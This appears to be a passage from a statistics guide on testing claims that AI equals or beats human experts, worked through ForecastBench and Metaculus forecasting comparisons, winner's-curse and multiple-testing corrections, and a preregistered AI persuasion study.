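A study's conclusion depends on where the interval for the AI's lead lies relative to zero and to the margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose a hospital sets the margin at 10 points before the test. The study shows superiority if the whole interval is above zero. It shows non-inferiority if the whole interval is above −10, meaning that the AI may be worse than the experts, but by less than the margin. It shows equivalence, also called parity, if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10. If the interval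 contains zero and extends below −10, the result is inconclusive.

| 95% interval for the AI's lead | Finding with a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 3 to 21 | Superiority |
| −4 to 16 (the invented test) | Non-inferiority |
| −7 to 6 | Equivalence |
| 1 to 8 | Superiority and equivalence |
| −8 to −1 | Equivalence, although the AI is worse |
| −14 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| −25 to −12 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |

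An AI can be both superior and equivalent because "superior" means better by any amount, while "equivalent" means the difference is too small to matter. Very large studies often produce this result.

Non-inferiority is enough when the AI has some other advantage. For example, a hospital with no specialist on duty at night only needs an AI that is not much worse than a specialist.

The verdict can depend on the margin, so anyone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can pick the verdict. For example, the invented test shows non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points but is inconclusive with a margin of 3.

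A margin can also be too wide to be useful. The invented test had yes/no questions, so flipping a coin would get about 50 of 100 right, 14 fewer than the expert. With a margin of 15 points, a large enough study would show that coin flips are equivalent to the expert. Medical researchers avoid this problem when they compare a new drug with an old one by setting the margin below the old drug's advantage over a placebo.

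### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and a very small study can't provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. If an expert gets five questions right and the AI gets all five wrong, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A developer who asks only five questions is therefore certain to find "no significant difference" between the AI and the expert, however badly the AI does.

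A study with ten questions is hardly better. If only the expert is right on 30% of questions and only the AI is right on 10%, the AI is 20 points worse, but the study would miss that difference about 97% of the time.

A test for equivalence starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as the margin. The standard method is called two one-sided tests. In the invented test, the AI's lead was 6 points with a standard error of 5.1, and the margin is again 10:

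- Is the AI less than 10 points worse? The lead is 16 points above −10, or 3.2 standard errors, so p = 0.0008.
- Is the AI less than 10 points better? The lead is 4 points below 10, or 0.8 standard errors, so p = 0.21.

Researchers can claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here the larger one is 0.21, so they can't claim equivalence, because the AI may be more than 10 points better. Non-inferiority requires only the test against −10, which the AI passes.

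Passing both tests at the 0.05 level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval inside the margin. Requiring a 95% interval, as in the table, is somewhat stricter.

A small study can't pass these tests merely by failing to detect a difference, because its wide interval will extend beyond the margin. The required number of questions comes from the sample-size formula, with the margin replacing the difference to detect and, for 80% power, 3.24 replacing 2.80. If the AI and the expert are truly equal and disagree on 26% of questions, showing equivalence within 10 points takes about 270 questions, and showing it within 5 points takes about 1,090.

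### How ForecastBench compares 2026 with 2024

In 2026 the most prominent claim of parity between AI and experts came from ForecastBench, the forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

Every round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which the institute takes from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series. A system's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the two halves.

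The human side of the comparison is much smaller. According to *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026 the outcomes of 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions were known. The AI forecasts are compared with the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. The overall score weights the two question types equally, so the 57 market questions together count as much as the 521 dataset questions.

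The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so nobody can compare them with the superforecasters question by question. The institute instead adjusts each score for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Suppose an AI scores 0.060 on newer questions where the market scores 0.080. Its raw score is 0.023 better than the superforecasters', but most of that difference is due to easier questions. Its adjusted score is −0.020, which is only 0.0027 better than theirs.

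The adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. *The Copier Line* found that this is not quite true, because forecasters beat the market by more when its price is close to 50%. Correcting for this would only raise the superforecasters' advantage from 0.0173 to 0.0179, but the correction doesn't account for changes in the markets' accuracy since 2024. If the markets have become more accurate, a lead of 0.02 is harder to achieve now and the adjustment gives today's AI systems too little credit, while if they have become less accurate, it gives them too much.

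Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them. An old model may do badly on new questions only because its knowledge is out of date, which would make the questions look harder than they are and give newer models too much credit for answering them. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty one year after its training cutoff.

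Comparing scores published at different times can also mislead. In March 2026 the institute began converting Brier scores into a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the conversion adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen by 37%. Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 in August, which was 1 point above the superforecasters' August score but almost 4 points below their April score.

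### The parity claim of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters". AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi AI's system had since ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about one-off events.

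The announcement called several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. They come from ordinary significance tests, which don't show how large a difference the data rule out.

A p-value of 0.41 means that the observed gap is about 0.2 standard errors. That could be a tiny gap measured precisely or a large gap measured badly, and only the standard error can tell them apart. It can be estimated for the market questions, because *The Copier Line* gives an interval for each side's advantage over the market. Cassi AI's advantage was 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). These imply standard errors of 0.0089 and 0.0086, and therefore

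standard error of the difference = √(0.0089² + 0.0086²) = 0.0124

Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is 0.005, with an interval from about −0.020 to 0.029. In the earlier example, a forecaster who was always ten percentage points off scored 0.01 worse per question, and 0.01 would be a reasonable margin. The interval extends well below −0.01 and well above 0.01, so with that margin the result is inconclusive.

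More AI forecasts would narrow the interval only to a limit set by the human forecasts. Even if Cassi AI's system answered a million questions, the superforecasters' standard error would still be 0.0086, and the interval would still extend 0.017 to either side of the estimate. To show equivalence within 0.01 on market questions, the institute would need human forecasts on about 450 resolved questions, about eight times as many as it has.

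The overall scores are similarly uncertain. The market half alone contributes a standard error of about 0.006 to the overall comparison. Cassi AI's system ranks highest and has the highest p-value, so the systems with lower p-values probably trail the superforecasters. If the market score of Google DeepMind's system is about as uncertain as Cassi AI's, its p-value of 0.14 means that the system trails by about 0.007 and could truly trail by as much as 0.019. That is slightly more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters led the best language models in early 2026.

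The institute cautioned that the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the results depended on which questions had resolved so far. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which it said made the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". This is correct, but the intervals don't establish parity either, because they are wide enough that superforecasters could still be ahead.

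Later writers mostly left out the caveats. In August, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, repeated the claim of probable parity in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but he kept the institute's meaning by explaining that it meant "statistically indistinguishable". In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the institute's announcement as an example of AI forecasters that "equal or beat" the best humans. That may well be true of the newest systems, but the announcement shows neither equality nor superiority.

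### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment published its objections on 24 July. It sells human forecasts, but its arguments have to be judged separately from that interest.

Good Judgment objects to the age of the 2024 baseline and to how the superforecasters worked. They forecast largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas Good Judgment's own teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. It cites research from the Good Judgment Project, including a randomised trial, in which teams consistently beat individuals. This second objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because the institute compared AI with the median of a panel, and matching that panel would not imply matching a team.

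Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems mostly copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the "current market price of 36% is about right". Giving both sides the price is fair, but it makes them look more alike than they are. On market questions, the institute's own test models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

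*The Copier Line* calculates that a program that only submitted the price it saw would score 0.0076 worse than the later price used for the adjustment, and so would trail the superforecasters by only about 0.025. With a margin of 0.03, a large enough study would find this program equivalent to superforecasters, because the margin is too generous, as in the coin example. Any useful margin for market questions has to be well below 0.025. Cassi AI's system does seem to do more than copy, since the interval above puts it at most 0.020 behind the superforecasters.

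Good Judgment's own evidence has the same weakness as the claim it criticises. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did not outperform the market, but the newspaper concluded that it "at least does not perform worse". That is a claim of non-inferiority based on only about 14 decisions, because the Federal Reserve meets eight times a year.

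According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at predicting the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. Its main example is the cut in September 2025, which superforecasters gave a probability of 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Compared with a market price of 92%, their Brier score was 0.0064 better. If the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged, their score would have been 0.154 worse than the market's, a difference 24 times as large. A few correct forecasts at 100% are therefore weak evidence that someone is better than the market. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work. It concedes that the sample is small, but a small sample could not have shown equality anyway.

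Superforecasters have criticised ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who answered a survey by the institute in early 2026. Many pointed out that data-heavy questions favour AI. One, however, called beating the superforecaster median "a much higher bar" than being competitive, because it requires excellent calibration on many odd kinds of question.

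A new round with superforecasters would settle part of the dispute, since they and the AI systems could answer the same questions in the same month. The institute planned such a round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published results by early December. Good Judgment has already objected that if the superforecasters work alone again, the round will only bring the comparison up to date.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

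In its July reply, Good Judgment approved of one rival test, praising Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date. It noted that Metaculus's professionals had led the AI systems in every contest "by a large margin". The latest contest published at the time was from the second quarter of 2025. On 2 September, Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the margin had shrunk to about one point.

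The Metaculus contests avoid several of ForecastBench's problems. Ten professional forecasters answer a random selection of the bots' questions, so the comparison is paired and needs no adjustment for difficulty. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which made them the kind of team Good Judgment wants. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The main limitation is that all the questions resolve within a few months.

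Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten bots into a team forecast, using the median for yes/no questions. To keep lucky scores out of the comparison, it chose the ten for spring 2026 from 173 bots by their results on the 198 scored questions that the professionals did not answer.

The head-to-head score for a yes/no question is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the professionals give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 47. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means that the professionals did better.

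For scale, a forecaster who always says 70% for events with a true probability of 80% would trail a perfect forecaster by 2.6 points on average, and one who always says 66% would trail by 4.8.

No margin was set for these contests, but the smallest margin at which each result would show equivalence is the distance from zero to the farther end of its interval.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Smallest margin that gives equivalence |
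|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 18.8 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 28.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 (calculated from p-values) | About 6.5 |

Treating "not significant" as "equal" can mislead, as the result from the fourth quarter of 2024 shows. The professionals' lead was not significant, so the two teams were "statistically indistinguishable", just as in spring 2026. But the estimated gap was 8.9 points, about what a forecaster would lose by saying 30% or 70% for events that really have a 50% chance. The professionals won the next two contests by 18 and 20 points.

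The four early scores do not show that the bots were getting worse, either. As Metaculus noted after the fourth contest, the true score could have been about −15 throughout, since that value lies inside all four intervals. The comparison may also have changed, because the 2025 contests added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which were hard for the bots, and the professionals had become more practised at working as a team. Meanwhile, a simple Metaculus bot built on GPT-4o fell from 4th place among the bots to 82nd of 96 within a year, with only minor changes to its setup, which suggests that the other bots were improving. A frozen baseline goes out of date, but when a live baseline such as the professionals also improves, changes in the gap show only which side improved faster.

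The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, with an interval of roughly 9 to 28. That gain is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the bots have greatly narrowed the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have closed it.

### How close to a tie

*FutureEval Spring Results* warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". With a margin of 5 points, the result would in fact narrowly show equivalence, but a margin that wide treats the difference between a forecast of 66% and one of 80% as negligible. With a margin of 2.5 points, the result is inconclusive.

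The interval implies that the score had an SD of about 18 points across questions. With that much variation and 99 questions, Metaculus could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. If the bots' true deficit was 1.25 points, the contest had about a 10% chance of finding it statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 contests of the same size. The bots would change over that many contests, so the result would describe a mixture of old and new systems.

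The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, or about 63 of 99. If each question were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Judged by number of wins, the professionals would therefore have been significantly better. But a forecaster can win most questions and still be worse on average. Suppose events have a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while a rival says 5%. The rival wins nine times out of ten, by 5 points each time, and loses by 69 points on the tenth, for an average of −2. Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins were by larger amounts than the professionals' wins, which fits this pattern.

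The average also hides differences between types of question. In spring the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. Metaculus cautions that these samples are small; only nine questions were multiple-choice. If the differences are real, though, the bots would have come out ahead in a contest with more numerical questions.

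On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* a deficit of only 0.26 points for the bots, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is weaker evidence of a tie than the spring result, even though the estimate is closer to zero and the p-value is closer to 1, because the standard error is larger. A p-value of 0.935 means that the gap was about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error was about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. Wilson's p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring implies a similar standard error for the summer score, about 3.1. The summer interval is therefore about −6.5 to 6, and a margin of 5 points that would give equivalence in spring would leave the summer result inconclusive.

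If the professionals again answered about 100 questions, the SD must have risen from 18 points to more than 30. A few extreme questions can cause this, because the logarithm in the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the bots give an event 2%, the professionals give it 20%, and it happens, the bots score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions, this one result lowers their average score by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap in spring.

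Combining the spring and summer results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a deficit of about 1 point and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This estimate is a little more precise than either season's alone, if we assume the true gap was the same in both. It still doesn't show equivalence within 2.5 points.

These results apply to a team of ten bots, and a single bot would probably do worse. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. Larger teams were not always better, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer. Individual bots are also catching up with the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

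In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete as individuals, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Astral Codex Ten described this result as a "statistical dead heat". But the Cup has only about fifty questions. If scores there vary as much as in the spring contest between professionals and bots, the Cup can reliably detect only gaps of more than 7 points, so a dead heat was likely even if one side was clearly better.

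A larger contest could settle the matter in one season. If bots and professionals are truly equal and scores vary as they did in spring, about 550 questions would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2.5 points. Six teams of ten professionals could cover them at about 92 questions per team. Testing sixty professionals instead of ten would also give a better idea of how good such forecasters are in general.

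## Many systems, many tests, and the best result reported

The AI's lead of 70 to 64 in the invented test would be much weaker evidence if the developer had tested ten AI systems and reported only the best. Anyone who runs enough comparisons will eventually find an AI that seems to beat the experts, even if none of the AIs is better.

### How false positives accumulate

If there is no true difference between the AI and the experts, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Half of all false positives favour the experts, so the chance of at least one that favours the AI is 40%.

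| Independent tests | False positives expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in the AI's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 78% |

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic edits to prompts, uses the example of 60 tests to explain why some edits will seem to matter by chance.

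The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are independent, but the other two columns assume independence. In practice, researchers often compare many AI systems with the same few experts. If those experts perform worse than usual, every system looks better than it is, so false positives tend to be concentrated in a few such studies, while most have none.

The number of tests grows quickly when researchers also compare the AI systems with each other, since *K* systems make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's methods for adding error bars to AI tests were designed for comparing two models, and proposes a joint method for comparing three or more.

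### Why the top score is too high

A system's score is its true level plus some luck. If ten systems are equally good, the one with the highest score is the luckiest, and its score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above its true level. For the best of two systems the figure is 0.56, and for the best of a hundred it is 2.5. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

The overestimate is smaller when all the systems answer the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers every score. Suppose ten AI systems and an expert are all equally good, and any two disagree on 26% of questions, as in the invented test. After 100 questions, the best of the ten systems would lead the expert by 5.5 points on average. The AI led by 6 points in the invented test, so if it was the best of ten systems, luck could easily explain the whole lead.

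In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 public leaderboards. One was SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, where two of 173 systems shared the top score of 79.2% in February 2026. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on that sample, and recorded how much better the winner did on the sample than on all 500 tasks. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the results, and scaled the average down because luck matters more in a smaller sample.

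By this estimate, the leaders' true level was 78.3%, or 0.9 points below their score. The gap is only about half a standard error because all the systems did the same tasks and most were too far behind to win by luck. But seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Increases that small may still reflect real progress, since luck inflated the earlier records too, but they are poor evidence of it.

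The estimates for the other leaderboards ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. Xu and colleagues checked their method by choosing a winner on half of each test's tasks and scoring that winner again on the other half. On average the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. A longer test also reduces the overestimate, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

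A developer can avoid the problem without any formula by choosing the best system on one set of questions and comparing it with experts on another. Metaculus did this when it picked ten bots for its contest with professional forecasters.

### Correcting for many tests

Suppose researchers compare five AI systems with the same experts and get p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four of the five differences are significant.

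The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be at or below 0.01. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant findings that are false. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest. The cutoff for each is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. They find the largest p-value at or below its cutoff, then declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

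| System | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | Adjusted p-value (Benjamini-Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.056 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Only A is significant under Bonferroni, A and B are significant under Holm, and all three of A, B and C are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. To see why the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for C is 0.03, suppose none of the five systems truly differed from the experts. A cutoff of 0.03 would then produce 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 false positives on average, which is 5% of three findings. If B's p-value were 0.025 instead of 0.012, it would be above B's own cutoff of 0.02, but B would still be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg because C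 meets its cutoff.

The last column expresses the same rule as an adjusted p-value, which researchers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula:

adjusted p-value = smallest value of (p-value × number of tests / rank), taken over this test and all those below it in the list

Bonferroni and Holm suit claims where a single false finding would do damage, such as a headline that a particular AI beats doctors. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a leaderboard that people use to choose systems for further testing, where one false lead in twenty does little harm and Bonferroni would miss many real differences. But the 5% applies to the whole list of findings. A finding with a p-value just below the cutoff is much more likely to be false than one with a p-value far below it, so Benjamini-Hochberg gives weak support to a claim about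 one entry picked from the list.

The choice of correction for multiple tests can change a study's conclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) presents a test of AI assistants and examines how its three measures correlate with six existing benchmarks. For the Recovery measure, three of the six correlations were significant both without a correction and under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none was significant under the Holm correction.

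Stricter cutoffs also require more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that with 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 3.23 and multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.11. The comparison that needed 560 questions for 80% power would then need about 1,180.

Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a mistake in how researchers count their evidence. *Tacet* (2026) describes applying the strict Bonferroni correction to 8,911 comparisons on SWE-bench. When each task counted as independent evidence, 6,467 of the comparisons were still significant. This overstates the evidence, because tasks from the same software project are not independent.

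### Tests that nobody counts

A correction works only if it covers every test that the researchers ran. *evalci* ranks nine language models, which leaves eight gaps between neighbours, but the software corrects for all 36 pairs that it compared. After that correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant. Other tests are harder to count because they seldom appear in a ranking or a paper:

- A developer who tries ten prompts and reports the best one has in effect tested ten systems.
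- A different scoring rule can change a conclusion even if the forecasts stay the same. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved the projected date of parity with superforecasters from March to May 2027. A trend that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.
- An AI that is no better than doctors overall may seem better in one specialty. With ten specialties and independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding in the AI's favour is 22%.
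- Developers often enter several versions of a system. In July 2026 the company Torchcast had the top three entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. All three may be very good, but a company with three entries also has three chances to be lucky.
- Researchers may keep adding questions until the result is significant. If they check after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, the chance of a false positive at one of the ten checks is about 19%.

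With five prompts, three scoring rules, four subgroups and two versions, a developer can run 120 tests. If the AI and the experts were equally good, an average of six of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The tests are not independent, because they share much of the same data, but they still give the developer far more than one chance to find a significant result by luck.

Researchers can solve the stopping problem by fixing the number of questions in advance, or by using wider intervals that remain valid however often they check the results. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies the second approach to leaderboards, which need it because many update continuously and the first time an AI passes the experts is reported as news. Cassi AI's system first ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions on 29 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute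 announced probable parity on 16 July. The system was still ahead in August, so its lead was not just a one-day fluctuation. Even so, the first of hundreds of entries to pass the superforecasters has probably had some good luck.

### 527 entries against the market price

On 21 August 2026, *The Copier Line* published an analysis of ForecastBench that counts all the tests. Its author uses the pseudonym Dominus, so readers cannot check the author's identity or interests. But the code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

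Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus calculated the difference between the entry's Brier score and the market price's, then resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval. Without a correction for multiple tests, only Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the market. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, no entry was significantly better and 442 were significantly worse.

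Without the correction, however, the post counts only 437 entries as significantly worse. Correcting a test cannot make more of its results significant, so the two counts must come from different tests. The 437 are the entries whose whole 95% interval was on the losing side, which requires a one-sided p-value below 0.025. The 442 probably come from applying Benjamini-Hochberg to one-sided p-values, which would give a looser cutoff of 0.05 × 442/527 = 0.042. By either count, about five entries in six did significantly worse than the market.

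Two wins are also about as many as luck would produce. Excluding the 437 clear losers leaves 90 entries. If all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market, 2.5% of them, or 2.2, would have intervals entirely on the winning side.

Dominus corrected the wins and losses separately, which affects whether the two wins count as findings. In a single list of two-sided tests, their p-values would double to about 0.008 and 0.034, and the hundreds of losses would raise the cutoff to about 0.041, so both wins would count. But a 5% false discovery rate allows about 22 false findings among 440, and both wins could easily be among them. In a separate list of 527 possible wins, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.000095, unless several others are nearly as small.

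The test was stricter than the post describes, though. It compared the entries with the later price that ForecastBench uses for scoring, whereas the post says they lost to the price they were shown. The later price is more accurate by 0.0076, so some of the 442 entries may have done no worse than a program that copied the price it saw.

Cassi AI's system would lead by about 0.030 instead of 0.022 if it were measured against the price in the prompt. If the standard error stayed the same, that lead would be 3.3 standard errors, still below the 3.7 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 527 one-sided tests.

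Dominus also calculated what copying the market price would score on the 0–100 Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The copied price has a Brier score of 0.0845, so it scores 70.9 on the index. For forecasters who can see the price, that is a better baseline than the 50 scored by always answering 50%. In August the superforecasters beat the copied price by 4.7 points and Cassi AI's system beat it by 5.7. ForecastBench's own test models had a median of 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

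Dominus reports the two wins without correcting for 527 tests because other people had already named both entries. The Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi AI's system in July, and Good Judgment's reply had defended the superforecasters. Testing a hypothesis that someone else has already published needs no such correction, because the entry wasn't chosen by searching through all 527.

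This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparator since 2024 regardless of their score. It is weaker for Cassi AI's system, which the institute named because it had just scored above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions. Naming the system in July does not remove the luck that helped it reach that position, so its p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 may well be the stronger result. Testing only on questions that resolved after 16 July would remove most of this problem.

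The corrected test also does not rule out that some entries are better than the market. An entry measured as precisely as Cassi AI's would need a true lead of about 0.041 to have an 80% chance of showing a significant win after the Bonferroni correction. The market's Brier score is only 0.077, so the entry's score would have to be less than half the market's.

An AI can also be useful without beating the market. Bridgewater's forecasting system did worse than the price on heavily traded markets, but Alur and colleagues found that combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. The forecasts therefore contained information that the price did not reflect. Testing only whether an entry beats the market misses this contribution, which can be detected by testing whether the entry improves the market's forecast.

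### A study planned in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting the data. It lets readers count the planned tests and check whether the researchers reported the comparison they had planned, though it does not make the results less noisy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Software assigned them at random to a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. In the fourth experiment, participants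 could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Human comparator | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| World championship debaters (56) | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching (43) | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm (19) | 5.9 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5) |
| Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity (18) | 14.7 pence of the £1 bonus (11.3 to 18.1) |

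The AI also did better than members of the public, including the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. In the first two experiments, it moved opinions 13.9 points further than the neutral conversation did. The human experts had good conditions by the standards of such studies. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments.

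The design limits the winner's curse in several ways. The first three experiments combined results from several AI models instead of reporting the best one. For the donation experiment, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 because it had done best earlier, but tested it on new conversations. Likewise, they chose the tournament winners before the main experiments began. They also planned to collect about 1,000 conversations for each human group, so they were not free to stop when the results looked good.

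Hackenburg and colleagues did not correct their main comparisons for multiple testing, but the largest differences would still be significant if they had. The lead over the canvassers on policy questions is about seven standard errors, which would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

The paper also compares the AI with 318 human persuaders one at a time. If every persuader had been as good as the AI, one-sided tests at the 5% level would have made about 16 of them seem significantly better by chance. The paper reports that no individual persuader exceeded the AI, so there is no sign that the averages hide a group of people who can beat it. However, each debater had only about 18 conversations before coaching, too few to rule out one exceptional person.

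The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and answered within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, almost exactly its earlier lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. The paper calls the result a tie, but comparisons of similar size in this study have intervals of about ±1.6 points, so a true difference of a point or two remains possible.

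The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations is less certain than its lead over them in pence. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be below two or above ten.

More participants would not remove the study's other limits. It covered ten policy positions and one charity, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The participants were paid volunteers. Everyone communicated by text, and canvassers may do better in person. The chat software blocked pasting and kept the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This stopped them from using AI-written text, but also from using the prepared answers a professional would use.

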